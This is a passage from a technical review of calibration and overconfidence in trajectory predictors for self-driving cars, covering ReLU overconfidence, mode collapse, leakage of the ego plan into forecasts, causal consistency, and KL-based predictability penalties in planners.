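The first term of the loss rewards a small spread, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the spread. In theory the two should balance, since the best constant spread is the root mean squared error. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that in practice a network can lower the loss more easily by improving its central prediction than by learning a meaningful spread, so the spread may end up far too small or too large.

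Their results for Social-LSTM, an older pedestrian predictor, show both faults. Averaged over four scenes, the region meant to contain 39 percent of true positions contained 54 percent, and the region meant to contain 99 percent contained only 89 percent. The predicted spread was too wide for ordinary steps and too narrow for unusual ones. The outer region matters more for avoiding collisions, and about 11 positions in 100 fell outside it instead of the expected 1. These tests also used familiar scenes.

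### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many classifiers become almost certain when the input is extreme enough. A classifier computes a score for each possible outcome and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. With two outcomes, only the difference d between the scores matters, and the outcome with the higher score gets probability

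1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The theorem applies to networks made of linear layers, common forms of pooling, and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input x, the probability the network gives to one of the outcomes approaches 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α. "Almost any" means that a direction picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem also requires that no two outcomes have scores that respond to the input in exactly the same way, a condition that Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break.

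The proof is short:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it.
2. A ray that starts at zero and passes through x can't leave a region and come back, because the stretch in between would have to belong to that region too. It visits each region at most once, so eventually it enters one and stays there.
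3. In that last region, every score is a straight-line function of α. Unless two outcomes tie for the steepest line, one of them pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose "yields" leads "doesn't yield" by 2 at some distance from the data, and that its lead grows in proportion to the distance. The predictor then gives yielding a probability of 88 percent. Three times as far out, the lead is 6 and the probability is 99.75 percent, although no recording supports the increase. The planner's threshold of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 2.2, so going a tenth further out than the first point would be enough to make the car enter. Under the same theorem, "doesn't yield" could have the steeper line in another direction, and the car would wait with equally little justification.

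Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it, because the rise comes from the shape of the function the network computes. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes far from its training data.

Much of this may not carry over to a car. The theorem describes what happens as α goes to infinity, but engines, tyres and kerbs limit how unusual a plan can be. A forced entry may differ from the nearest recorded one by only a second or a few metres. Many current predictors use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input together, so these predictors aren't piecewise linear and the proof doesn't apply to them. The theorem also covers only probabilities, not the spread around a predicted path, which could grow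 or shrink with distance from the training data.

Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary images are more relevant because pixel values have limits too. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On new pictures of those ten things, the probability it gave its top answer averaged 95 percent. On photographs of house numbers, where every available answer was wrong, it averaged 80 percent, and on random noise 83 percent. Confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs, but not nearly enough. When they searched near noise images for the inputs that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 100 percent.

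### Drifting towards a typical answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce wild, confident answers. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on inputs that were progressively less like the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, which was often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. For a network that outputs a mean and a spread, it is the average value with a large spread.

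Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the learned weights, so their signals shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which don't vary with the input. This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, because their mathematical analysis covers only inputs below a fixed size. Inputs in real plans are also limited in size, so the drift towards a constant may be a better guide to a forced entry than the theorem.

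A typical answer is cautious if the outcomes are about equally common. With ten equally common kinds of object, a classifier that drifts all the way to the typical answer gives each one a probability of 10 percent. But suppose the predictor learned about yielding from recorded entries, and the other driver made room in 95 percent of them because people mostly entered when it was safe, without forcing anyone to react. A predictor that falls back on the typical answer then gives a 95 percent chance of yielding even for a forced entry. If the true figure there is 60 percent, the prediction is badly overconfident.

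Falling back on the typical answer could also make the car too cautious. If the training examples include every moment when a car waited at the line, the circulating car usually went first, so the predictor would forecast that the circulating car will keep going. The answer the network drifts towards therefore depends on which moments the engineers counted as examples. If the predicted spread in the other car's position drifts towards a large value, the planner will leave more room. The predictor could then be suitably uncertain about where the other car will be but still far too confident that it will yield.

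Kang and colleagues see the drift toward the typical answer as useful if that answer leads to a safe action. They gave a network 1 point for naming an image correctly, −4 for a wrong name and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, naming any one of them earns −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict points declined more often as the images became noisier. This approach may not work at a roundabout. Entering still scores better than waiting when the other car has a 95 percent chance of yielding, so a planner whose model falls back on that average would enter.

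Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Deliberately misleading images moved a classifier's outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs followed the pattern when the images were blurred but not when speckled noise was added. The noise raised its age estimates, so the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. Searching for plans with good forecasts is a little like searching for misleading images, and a forced entry shares most of its features with entries that went well. Both are reasons to doubt that a predictor will fall back on a typical answer when it matters. Kang and colleagues tested no trajectory predictors, so whether one would do so is still a guess.

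### What happens to forecasts in riskier scenes

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) tested trajectory predictors on riskier traffic than the predictors had been trained on. They scored about 170,000 recorded Waymo scenes for danger, including danger that a driver had averted. They identified averted danger by working out what would have happened if one road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. They held out the riskiest 20 percent of scenes for testing and trained two predictors on the rest. The collision rate below is the average number of times a predicted path collided with another road user's recorded path.

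| | Familiar scenes | Riskier scenes |
|---|---|---|
| End-point error, MTR | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| End-point error, A-VRNN | 5.26 m | 5.55 m |
| Collision rate, MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Collision rate, A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Collision rate, recorded paths | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The end-point error hardly changed, but the collision rate more than doubled for both predictors. Some of that increase came from the scenes themselves, since the recorded paths also overlapped more often. After subtracting the recorded rate as a rough correction, MTR's rate still rose from 0.039 to 0.083. With a random split of the scenes, it stayed at about 0.06.

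The end-point error uses only the best of several predicted paths, so it can stay low while the others become implausible. A path can also end within a metre or two of the right place and still go through another car. Anyone who checked only distance would have concluded that the riskier scenes were no harder for MTR. But Stoler and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether the stated uncertainty rose along with the collisions.

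### Missing paths

Sometimes the predictor omits an outcome altogether. In *mode collapse*, the model loses rarer possible paths and outputs only the most likely behaviour, or merges two different behaviours into a path that nobody would take. If all six forecast paths show the circulating car slowing down, a planner that checks for collisions with those paths will find none and assign a penalty of 0 to entering, when the true expected penalty is 40. A well-chosen spread around the six paths won't help much, because it describes only small departures from slowing down.

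Benchmarks may encourage this overconfidence. Knoche and colleagues point out that a distance score rewards a predictor for crowding its paths around the main behaviour, because one of them is then more likely to end very close to the recorded position. A path kept for a rare outcome improves the score only when that outcome occurs.

Hugenholtz (2024), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, looked for the problem in encounters where two vehicles' paths cross or merge. The direction in which one vehicle rotates around the other in a forecast shows which is predicted to go first. Hugenholtz tested four predictors that forecast the vehicles' movements jointly, using the nuScenes dataset from Boston and Singapore, and scored only forecasts made before the order became inevitable. The predictors got the order right more often as the encounter approached,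 but in some cases none of a model's forecasts contained the true order even just before the vehicles met. This error would matter at the roundabout, and it occurred with ordinary recorded driving.

### Does the stated uncertainty grow with the error?

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues come closest to answering this. They trained DSTIGCN, a recent pedestrian predictor, either on part of the test scene or on three other scenes. For each of 100 different predicted regions, they then compared the share of true positions it should have contained with the share it did contain. The average gap was 11 percentage points when the model had trained on part of the test scene and 20 when it had trained only on other scenes. The average position error grew much less, from 0.56 to 0.62 metres.

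They also designed a loss that trains the spread to match the errors. It reduced the gap to 6 points on familiar scenes, but the gap was 15 points on unfamiliar ones, which is worse than ordinary training gave on familiar scenes. Calibration was therefore worse on unfamiliar scenes, but we can't tell whether the predictor became overconfident, because the averages ignore the sign of the gap and the regions could have been too small or too large.

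A forecast's error margin may become less reliable when vehicles change manoeuvre than when they change city. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used past errors on the nuScenes driving dataset to set a margin around each forecast that should contain the true path 90 percent of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors, 90 percent of which were below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. But a margin set on vehicles driving straight contained only 67 percent of the paths of turning vehicles. A neural network should do better than this forecaster, which was bound to miss turns because it assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading.

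This also affects how far we can rely on tests in new places. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) built a predictor that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. They report substantially better calibration on nuScenes, in tests that included moving between locations. That suggests the design helps, but a new location might be a fairly easy test.

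All of these shifts come from choosing different recordings (riskier scenes, another street, turns in place of straight driving), not from a planner's actions. Tran and colleagues examined forecasts while a planner was driving, but they compared accuracy, which can improve while calibration gets worse. This happened on ETH, a small dataset that was one of the four scenes Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues used. Training on the other three scenes reduced the DSTIGCN model's average position error on ETH from 1.14 to 0.93 metres, but widened the gap between stated and actual coverage from 16 to 27 percentage points.

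## Why can a forecast that knows the ego plan expect too much yielding?

More recordings of the right kind would correct most of the forecast errors described so far, but one error in ego-conditioned predictors would remain even with unlimited recordings and a perfect fit. It arises because recorded drivers mostly pull out when they can see that the other driver is letting them in. A predictor trained on their behaviour correctly learns that other drivers usually make room for a car that pulls out. But a planner that means to pull out regardless needs to know how other drivers respond to a car that doesn't wait to be let in.

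### The case for giving the predictor the plan

A planner whose predictor doesn't receive the plan can't expect anyone to respond to what it does. In dense traffic every gap then looks too small, and the car may wait indefinitely. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, compared planners that shared one predictor in simulated lane changes. The planner that ignored its own influence completed 37.5 percent of the merges. Three versions that gave the predictor a plan completed between 56 and 62.5 percent, and the planner that the paper proposes completed 75 percent. (The paper gives the number of runs as 20, but these percentages fit 16.)

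Tolstaya and colleagues trained their Waymo predictor to forecast what another agent will do if the ego vehicle takes a given action. For each recorded scene, they picked one vehicle at random. In 95 percent of cases, they gave the network that vehicle's recorded future as though it were a plan, and trained the network to forecast the other vehicles. They left the plan out in the other 5 percent so that the same network could forecast with or without one.

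Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, giving the model the ego plan cut the probability-weighted average error of its forecast paths by 10 percent, but cut the error of the best of the six most likely paths by only 3 percent. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from moving probability between paths the model already forecast, such as "yields" and "goes first", and the decision at the roundabout depends on those probabilities.

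### What a recorded entry reveals about the other driver

In a new set of 1,000 recorded approaches to the roundabout, the circulating driver was willing to make room in 300. The human driver at the line could often tell from a nod or slight slowing, and entered in 90 percent of those 300 approaches, but in only 5 percent of those where the circulating driver was unwilling.

| | Driver at the line entered | Driver at the line waited | Total |
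|---|---|---|---|
| Circulating driver willing | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Circulating driver unwilling | 35 | 665 | 700 |

The other driver was willing in 270 of the 305 entries (88.5 percent). A predictor that can't detect the nod will forecast an 88.5 percent chance of a willing driver for a plan that enters, and a 4.3 percent chance (30 in 695) for a plan that waits. Entering appears to raise the chance by 84 percentage points, but it has no effect on willingness. A robot that enters without reading the other driver's signals meets the ordinary mix of drivers, only 30 percent of whom are willing.

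Some unwilling drivers will brake anyway once a car is in front of them. Suppose half of them do. The true chance that the other driver yields to the robot is then 30 percent plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 percent. The recordings also include these reactions in half of the 35 entries against unwilling drivers, so the forecast rises to 94 percent. With the penalties used earlier (10 for waiting, 100 for entering when the other driver doesn't yield), the planner enters because it calculates an expected penalty of about 6, when the true expected penalty is 35.

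The 94 percent correctly describes the recordings. An engineer who checked it against new recordings from the same roads would find it calibrated, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error. The error favours the assertive plan as long as recorded drivers prefer to go when others let them. Careful drivers in the training data make it larger. If the recorded drivers had entered against unwilling drivers 1 percent of the time instead of 5, the 88.5 percent would have been 97.5.

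### Observing a plan and imposing one

Tang and colleagues trace the problem to a distinction in the theory of causality between observing an event and causing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the second case with the *do-operator*, where do(x) means that someone sets x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. A *conditional* forecast treats the ego vehicle's plan as observed, while an *interventional* forecast treats it as imposed.

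For two cars, let hₜ be the state of the human-driven car at step t and rₜ the state of the robot car. Let s stand for where both cars start, and "past" for everything both cars did before step t. The two forecasts are then

conditional: p(h₁, …, h_T | s, r₁, …, r_T) = (1/Z) · Πₜ p(hₜ | past) · Πₜ p(rₜ | past)

interventional: p(h₁, …, h_T | s, do(r₁, …, r_T)) = Πₜ p(hₜ | past)

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both formulas contain the other driver's step-by-step reactions. The conditional forecast also multiplies each possible future by the chance that a human in the robot's seat would have driven this plan while the other car behaved that way. In the roundabout example those chances were 0.90 and 0.05, so futures with a willing driver counted 18 times as much.

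A causal graph shows the same difference. Each car's state at each step is a dot, and arrows run from both cars' states at one step to both cars' states at the next. The robot's state at step two is therefore evidence about what the human did at step one, because the human's behaviour helped cause it. A robot that follows a fixed plan is represented by deleting every arrow into the robot's states and keeping the arrows out of them. The human still reacts to the robot, but the robot's later states are no longer evidence about what the human did earlier.

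The conditional forecast describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance, as Tang and colleagues put it, but real drivers learn the plan only as the robot carries it out.

### Two cars heading for the same point

They demonstrated the difference in a simulation where two cars approach a crossing point, each from 15 metres away. The human-driven car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. Both normally follow a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed, with random noise added. The car that would arrive first at its current speed has right of way, and the other aims to stop at the crossing point. The human-driven car has right of way at the start because it is 1.9 seconds away, while the robot car is 3 seconds away. The robot car then follows an aggressive plan, accelerating at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second.

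Without the noise, and with the human car holding its speed, the robot would gain right of way after about three-quarters of a second. By then the human car would be 9 metres from the crossing point, and its driver would have to brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared to stop there, which is possible but leaves little margin.

Tang and colleagues compared the two distributions over the first two seconds, using 10,000 trials. To estimate the conditional one, they weighted the simulated futures by how well the robot's plan fitted them, as in the first formula. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, the human car did not always yield, and when it did, it began to slow much later than in the conditional forecast.

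The paper shows these results as histograms and gives no collision rate. The noise is also strong enough to change a car's speed by about 0.8 metres per second every fifth of a second. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size on a real road.

### Measuring the leak in real traffic

Nobody can rerun a recorded scene with a different plan, so Tang and colleagues looked for a sign of the problem in the recordings themselves. The ego vehicle's position four seconds from now can't influence what another driver does in the next two seconds. If the later part of a plan improves the forecast for those first two seconds, the predictor must be using it as evidence about the other driver.

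They tested Trajectron++, an established predictor, on the nuScenes dataset. They cut the ego vehicle's six-second future into three equal pieces and calculated a *Shapley value* for each, a measure from game theory that averages the improvement from adding that piece to every possible combination of the others. They replaced missing pieces with paths sampled from a version of the predictor that receives no plan.

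Trajectron++ takes in the plan by three routes. The first feeds it step by step into the part of the network that produces the forecast, so later parts of the plan can't affect earlier parts of the forecast. The second is used only during training. The third compresses the whole plan into a summary before the forecast begins, so the sixth second of the plan can affect the first second of the forecast. A second version of the model, called "masked", blocks this third route. The table gives each piece's average contribution to accuracy over the first two seconds.

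| | Plan for 0–2 s | Plan for 2–4 s | Plan for 4–6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, original | 0.0148 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 |
| Position error, masked | 0.0053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Log-likelihood, original | 0.0636 | 0.0192 | 0.0179 |
| Log-likelihood, masked | 0.0119 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

In the original predictor, nearly 40 percent of the benefit of knowing the ego plan came from parts of the plan that hadn't happened yet. Knowing the plan reduced position error by only about 2 centimetres on average, but the benefit varied a lot between scenes. Tang and colleagues point out that strongly interactive scenes are a small part of real traffic, and the harm would be confined to those scenes.

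The masked predictor gets a worse score. On a measure of how much probability the forecasts gave to the recorded paths, where lower is better, the version without a plan scored 1.86, the masked version 1.77 and the leaking version 1.61. The benchmark rewards the leak because every ego driver in the recordings was responding to the traffic. On such data the conditional forecast is the right answer, and any extra evidence about the other driver improves it. (Some of the lost score was probably legitimate. Blocking the summary also removed the first two seconds of the plan from it, and the contribution of that piece fell too.)

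In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in another Waymo predictor. Giving it one vehicle's complete future improved its main accuracy score for a second vehicle by 8.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent when they revealed that future only as it unfolded. They attribute the higher score largely to forecasts that would be "nonsensical" as reactions to the first vehicle.

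In their example, a self-driving car is stopped behind another car, and its planner evaluates moving forward into the space the other car occupies. In recordings, the car behind moves off because the one in front has done so, so a predictor that receives the whole plan may forecast that the car in front will move. The plan then looks safe, but carrying it out causes a rear-end collision. This version of the predictor has the higher benchmark score, so a team that chose by score alone would choose it.

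### Keeping later parts of the plan out of earlier forecasts

The fix is to build the predictor so that the ego vehicle's position at any moment can affect only the forecasts for later moments. MotionLM forecasts in half-second steps, and each vehicle's next step depends only on the steps all the vehicles have already taken. To test a plan, Seff and colleagues fix the ego vehicle's steps in advance and let the network generate the other vehicles' steps. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) do much the same with another step-by-step predictor, replacing the ego vehicle's forecast step with the planned one each time.

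*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) calls the requirement *causal consistency*. Its planner arranges the ego vehicle's options as a tree, in which several plans share a beginning and then branch. The forecasts are causally consistent if any two plans that are identical up to a given stage get identical forecasts up to that stage.

Suppose two plans both creep forward for one second, after which one enters the roundabout and the other stops. The circulating driver can't tell them apart during that first second. If the predictor still forecasts early braking for the plan that enters, the planner has two different forecasts for the same second. The planner also can't sensibly plan to creep forward, watch the other driver and then decide, because the forecast of what it will see already depends on the decision. Chen and colleagues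 show that forecasting stage by stage guarantees consistent forecasts if the predictor is deterministic. A predictor that draws random samples has to use the same random numbers for both plans.

Their condition applies between stages, so within a stage the end of the plan can still affect the beginning of the forecast. Longer stages allow more of this leakage. MotionLM's half-second steps allow little, and Seff and colleagues note that an alert driver needs at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

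### Cues that the predictor never sees

Putting events in the right order doesn't remove all the false evidence. Suppose the circulating driver nods before the forecast begins, and the predictor has no record of the nod. At the first step of the plan, the ego vehicle starts to roll. In the recordings, a car that started to roll had usually received a nod. From the second step onwards, the predictor therefore treats the ego vehicle's own first movement as evidence of yielding, and forecasts it with nearly the same confidence as before, even though it uses no information from the future.

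*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the term *delusion* for this kind of error, in which a system treats its own actions as evidence about the world. The error arises only when a hidden factor (a *confounder*) influences both the recorded actions and what followed them. A predictor that received every cue the recorded drivers had could therefore condition on the plan safely. The paper adds that delusions may not matter much in many practical settings. Nobody seems to have measured how much they matter in traffic, though Seff and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders limit their model.

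The hidden factor can also be a traffic light rather than the other driver's intention. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars slowing side by side at a junction because the light has changed. Their predictor can't distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other. The mistake is fairly harmless here, but it would be dangerous in the reverse case, where the plan is to drive straight through the junction. In recorded traffic, driving straight through is good evidence that the light is green, and hence that cross traffic will stop.

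Mustafa and colleagues provide some evidence that forecasts can expect too much yielding even when later parts of a plan can't affect earlier forecasts. They used a step-by-step predictor, which prevents that leak, and simulated 20 merges from an on-ramp with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. The three ordinary ego-conditioned planners collided in 15, 20 and 25 percent of the merges, compared with 10 percent for the planner that ignored its own influence on other drivers. The researchers attribute this to forecasts that overestimated how cooperative the other drivers were. They argue that ego-conditioning treats the ego vehicle as a leader to whom everyone else adapts.

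These results fit the hidden-cue explanation but don't prove it. The simulated drivers follow a formula and may just be less accommodating than the people in the training data. The planner proposed in the paper used the same predictor and had no collisions, so how a planner uses its forecasts must matter too. The proposed planner weighs several possible reactions to each plan, while one of the three planners that collided considers only the most likely one. With 20 runs each, the difference between no collisions and three could also be luck.

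### Plans that nobody drove

The interventional formula uses the probability of each reaction given everything both cars have done so far. For a forced entry, that probability has to be learned from the 35 approaches in 1,000 where someone entered against an unwilling driver. If the recorded drivers had been more careful and entered against only 1 percent of unwilling drivers, there would be 7 such approaches. More careful driving therefore inflates the conditional forecast and also leaves fewer examples from which a predictor could learn the interventional one, so the repaired network still has to extrapolate.

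Chen and colleagues tried to widen the range of plans by adding random noise to the recorded ego paths during training. They couldn't know how other drivers would have responded to the altered paths, so "for the lack of a better choice" they kept the original responses as the correct answers. This teaches the network that small changes to the ego plan don't affect how other drivers respond. They also penalised forecasts in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle. Because the ego path is fixed, the network can avoid this penalty only by forecasting that the other vehicle keeps clear. That is reasonable for most traffic, where people do avoid collisions, but when the ego vehicle forces its way into traffic, it amounts to assuming that the other driver yields.

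In simulation, conditioning forecasts on the ego plan helped the planner cover more ground with all three predictors tested. The share of time spent in collision fell with two of them, from 0.53 to 0.46 percent and from 1.30 to 0.97 percent, but rose from 0.63 to 1.00 percent with the third, which also produced the largest gain in ground covered. An assertive planner with over-optimistic forecasts would behave like this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation, and the results with the other two predictors count against a general rule.

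Tang and colleagues accept that correct ordering is only a basic requirement. They think training a predictor to be accurate for every possible plan would be prohibitively hard, and they recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar plans.

### A predictor that forecast collisions

Song, Ding and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *PiP*, which presents an early ego-conditioned predictor for motorway traffic, trained on the ego vehicle's actual future. In one congested scene, they gave PiP a series of increasingly aggressive lane changes. For the most aggressive, it forecast that another vehicle would collide with the ego vehicle. In a faster scene, it forecast a rear-end collision when the ego vehicle cut in and braked. The training data contained no collisions, so Song and colleagues take these forecasts as further evidence that the network generalises to new plans.

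The result shows that an ego-conditioned predictor won't always forecast that others make way. But it comes from a few chosen scenes, and nobody knows what the real drivers would have done. A network can also forecast a collision without having learned anything about collisions. If it mostly extends the other car's recent motion and makes little use of the plan, its forecast will collide with a plan that cuts across that motion. PiP may have worked partly in this way, because adding the plan as an input reduced its error five seconds ahead by only about 5 or 6 percent. A predictor with no plan input would produce even more forecasts that collide with the plan.

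PiP also lacks the repair. It reads the plan in reverse order to give the near future more weight, but it still compresses the whole plan into one summary before forecasting. Its forecasts can therefore depend on parts of the plan that the other drivers haven't seen.

Song and colleagues also tested whether people found the forecasts believable. They showed 25 participants 20 pairs of clips, each pairing a real recording with PiP's forecast for a different ego plan, and asked which clip looked unreasonable. Participants picked the forecast 52.2 percent of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the forecasts look like real traffic, but weak evidence that real drivers would yield as predicted. In one clip, the ego vehicle merges quickly and the car behind slows down for it, which looks reasonable whether or not that particular driver would have slowed down.

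## Does keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour reduce collisions?

The faults described so far mostly get worse as the planner moves away from the driving in the recordings, so an obvious remedy is to penalise it for doing so. In experiments that tried this, the vehicle usually drove more safely, and in one case collisions fell from about half of all runs to none. But nobody has shown that better forecasts made the driving safer, and the drop to no collisions has several other possible explanations.

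A predictor that forecasts every vehicle in a scene also forecasts the ego vehicle. Chiva Gil and colleagues at Delft University of Technology treat that forecast as an estimate of what other drivers expect the ego vehicle to do, and their planner penalises plans that depart from it. The method doesn't require retraining the predictor.

### Deriving the penalty

The penalty comes from *free energy*, a quantity borrowed from physics. Let x be a path for the ego vehicle, S(x) the cost of that path (for slowness, discomfort or passing too close to someone), and p(x) the probability density that the predictor gives it. For a positive number λ, the free energy is

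F = −λ log E_p[exp(−S(x)/λ)]

where E_p is an average over paths drawn from the forecast. F is low when the paths that the predictor expects are also cheap.

The planner has no control over p, but it does control its own plan, which the derivation treats as a narrow distribution q around the planned path. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns the average over p into an average over q without changing its value:

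F = −λ log E_q[exp(−S(x)/λ) · p(x)/q(x)]

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The minus sign in front reverses the inequality, so

F ≤ E_q[S(x)] + λ · KL(q‖p)

The last term contains the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], which is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The planner minimises the right-hand side, which is the plan's expected cost plus λ times its divergence from the forecast.

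F doesn't depend on q, so a better plan only brings the right-hand side closer to F. The two are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · exp(−S(x)/λ), which favours paths that are both likely under the forecast and low in cost. When λ is close to zero, only the cost matters, and when λ is very large, the planner copies the forecast.

The planner sums the divergence over the steps ahead, multiplying the term for step k by γᵏ. This recommended discount gives later steps less weight because the forecast will have changed by the time the vehicle reaches them. In one experiment γ was 0.6, so the fifth step ahead had a weight of about 8 percent.

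At the roundabout, human drivers entered in 305 of the 1,000 recorded approaches and waited in 695. A predictor based only on these counts gives entering a probability of 30.5 percent. If a plan commits to one option, its divergence is minus the logarithm of that option's probability, which is 1.19 for entering and 0.36 for waiting. The over-optimistic forecast of yielding put the expected cost of entering at about 6, against 10 for waiting. With λ above about 4.9, the planner waits, which is right because the true expected cost of entering was 35.

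However, nothing in the formula depends on whether the forecast of yielding was wrong. If the other driver were certain to yield, entering would be safe, but the planner would still wait at any λ above about 12. The penalty also treats a forced entry much like any other entry. Entries are fairly common, and the penalty discourages this one only because waiting is even more common.

### The two directions of the divergence

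The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and Chiva Gil and colleagues use both orders. Their derivation gives KL(plan‖forecast), an average over the positions in the plan. But when they explain how to calculate it by sampling, they draw the samples from the forecast, which gives KL(forecast‖plan).

Suppose a bollard is ahead, and the predictor assigns equal probability to passing it two metres to the left and two metres to the right. Each forecast path and the plan have a spread of half a metre.

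| | Plan passes on the left | Plan heads for the bollard |
|---|---|---|
| KL(plan‖forecast) | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| KL(forecast‖plan) | 15.3 | 7.3 |

With the plan first, the penalty for committing to one side is small, but with the forecast first, the plan has to cover both sides as well as it can, and the best compromise is the middle. The planner's collision cost should still steer it away from the bollard, but the predictability penalty would pull it towards the bollard.

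The order matters even when the forecast is a single bell curve. For one dimension, the master's thesis behind the paper, by Chiva Gil and colleagues, puts the plan first:

KL(plan‖forecast) = log(σ_f/σ_q) + (σ_q² + d²)/(2σ_f²) − ½

where σ_f is the spread of the forecast, σ_q the spread of the plan and d the distance between their centres. Dividing by the forecast's spread gives the planner more freedom where the predictor is unsure. If the forecast has a spread of two metres and the plan half a metre, a departure of one metre adds 0.125 to the divergence. In the other direction the divisor is the plan's own spread, and the same departure adds 2, or sixteen times as much. A planner that used that version would follow even a very vague forecast closely. The paper doesn't settle which direction its experiments used.

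### Collisions in four Waymo scenes

The main driving experiment used a predictor trained on Waymo's public motion dataset. The predictor forecasts three joint futures for up to 11 road users, including the ego vehicle. The planner generates many candidate plans by adding random noise to its previous controls, scores each one, and executes a weighted average that gives the best-scoring plans the most weight.

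Chiva Gil and colleagues chose four scenes that call for human-like interaction and ran each one 30 times at three values of λ. The other road users replayed their recorded paths. "Distance from human path" is the average gap between the ego vehicle's path and the one the human driver took in the recording.

| Scene | λ | Runs with a collision | Distance travelled | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
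| Crossing 1 | 0 | 43.3% | 74.5 m | 4.1 m |
| | 75 | 0% | 68.4 m | 3.4 m |
| | 120 | 0% | 55.8 m | 2.6 m |
| Crossing 2 | 0 | 86.6% | 75.8 m | 12.7 m |
| | 75 | 0% | 55.4 m | 4.6 m |
| | 120 | 23.3% | 37.5 m | 2.9 m |
| Intersection | 0 | 26.6% | 69.7 m | 24.8 m |
| | 75 | 0% | 72.7 m | 24.6 m |
| | 120 | 0% | 71.9 m | 19.9 m |
| Emergency | 0 | 53.3% | 61.4 m | 8.6 m |
| | 75 | 0% | 68.9 m | 2.0 m |
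| | 120 | 0% | 60.1 m | 1.5 m |

Without the penalty, the planner collided in 63 of 120 runs. At λ = 75 it never collided, and at λ = 120 it collided in seven runs, all in Crossing 2. The drop from 63 collisions to none is far too large to be luck, although 30 runs of a scene without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10 percent. The small number of scenes limits the result more, because repeating one scene 30 times doesn't tell us much about any other.

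The planner also started out crashing in more than half of its runs, which is poor even for hard scenes, so almost any restraint might have reduced collisions.

### Did the forecasts get better?

Chiva Gil and colleagues hypothesise that their predictor, which learned from scenes in which everyone drove like an expert, has to extrapolate when the planner drives very differently. It may then wrongly forecast that another vehicle will yield, so the planner drives overconfidently, makes good progress and sometimes crashes. In their explanation, the penalty keeps the planner near the training data, where the forecasts are better. As evidence, they point out that the ego vehicle stayed closer to the human path when λ was higher.

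This evidence is weak because the penalty acts directly on the ego vehicle's path, so we would expect the path to move closer to human driving even if no forecast improved. In the Intersection scene, collisions fell from 26.6 percent at λ = 0 to zero at λ = 75, but the distance from the human path barely changed, from 24.8 to 24.6 metres. The hypothesis could still be true, since a path can be 25 metres from one particular recording and still be an ordinary way to drive. But then distance from the human path is a poor measure of how familiar the driving is, and the paper has no other measure.

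Replaying recorded traffic could have produced much of the effect, because the recorded cars can't react to the planner. A forecast that another car would yield could come true only if its driver had slowed down in the recording. Otherwise, even a predictor that correctly gave the 65 percent chance of yielding at the roundabout would look badly wrong. If replay explains the effect, the assertive planner would crash much less often among simulated drivers who react, and most of the penalty's advantage would disappear. If Chiva Gil and colleagues are right, a good part of the advantage should remain, provided that the simulated drivers yield about as often as real ones.

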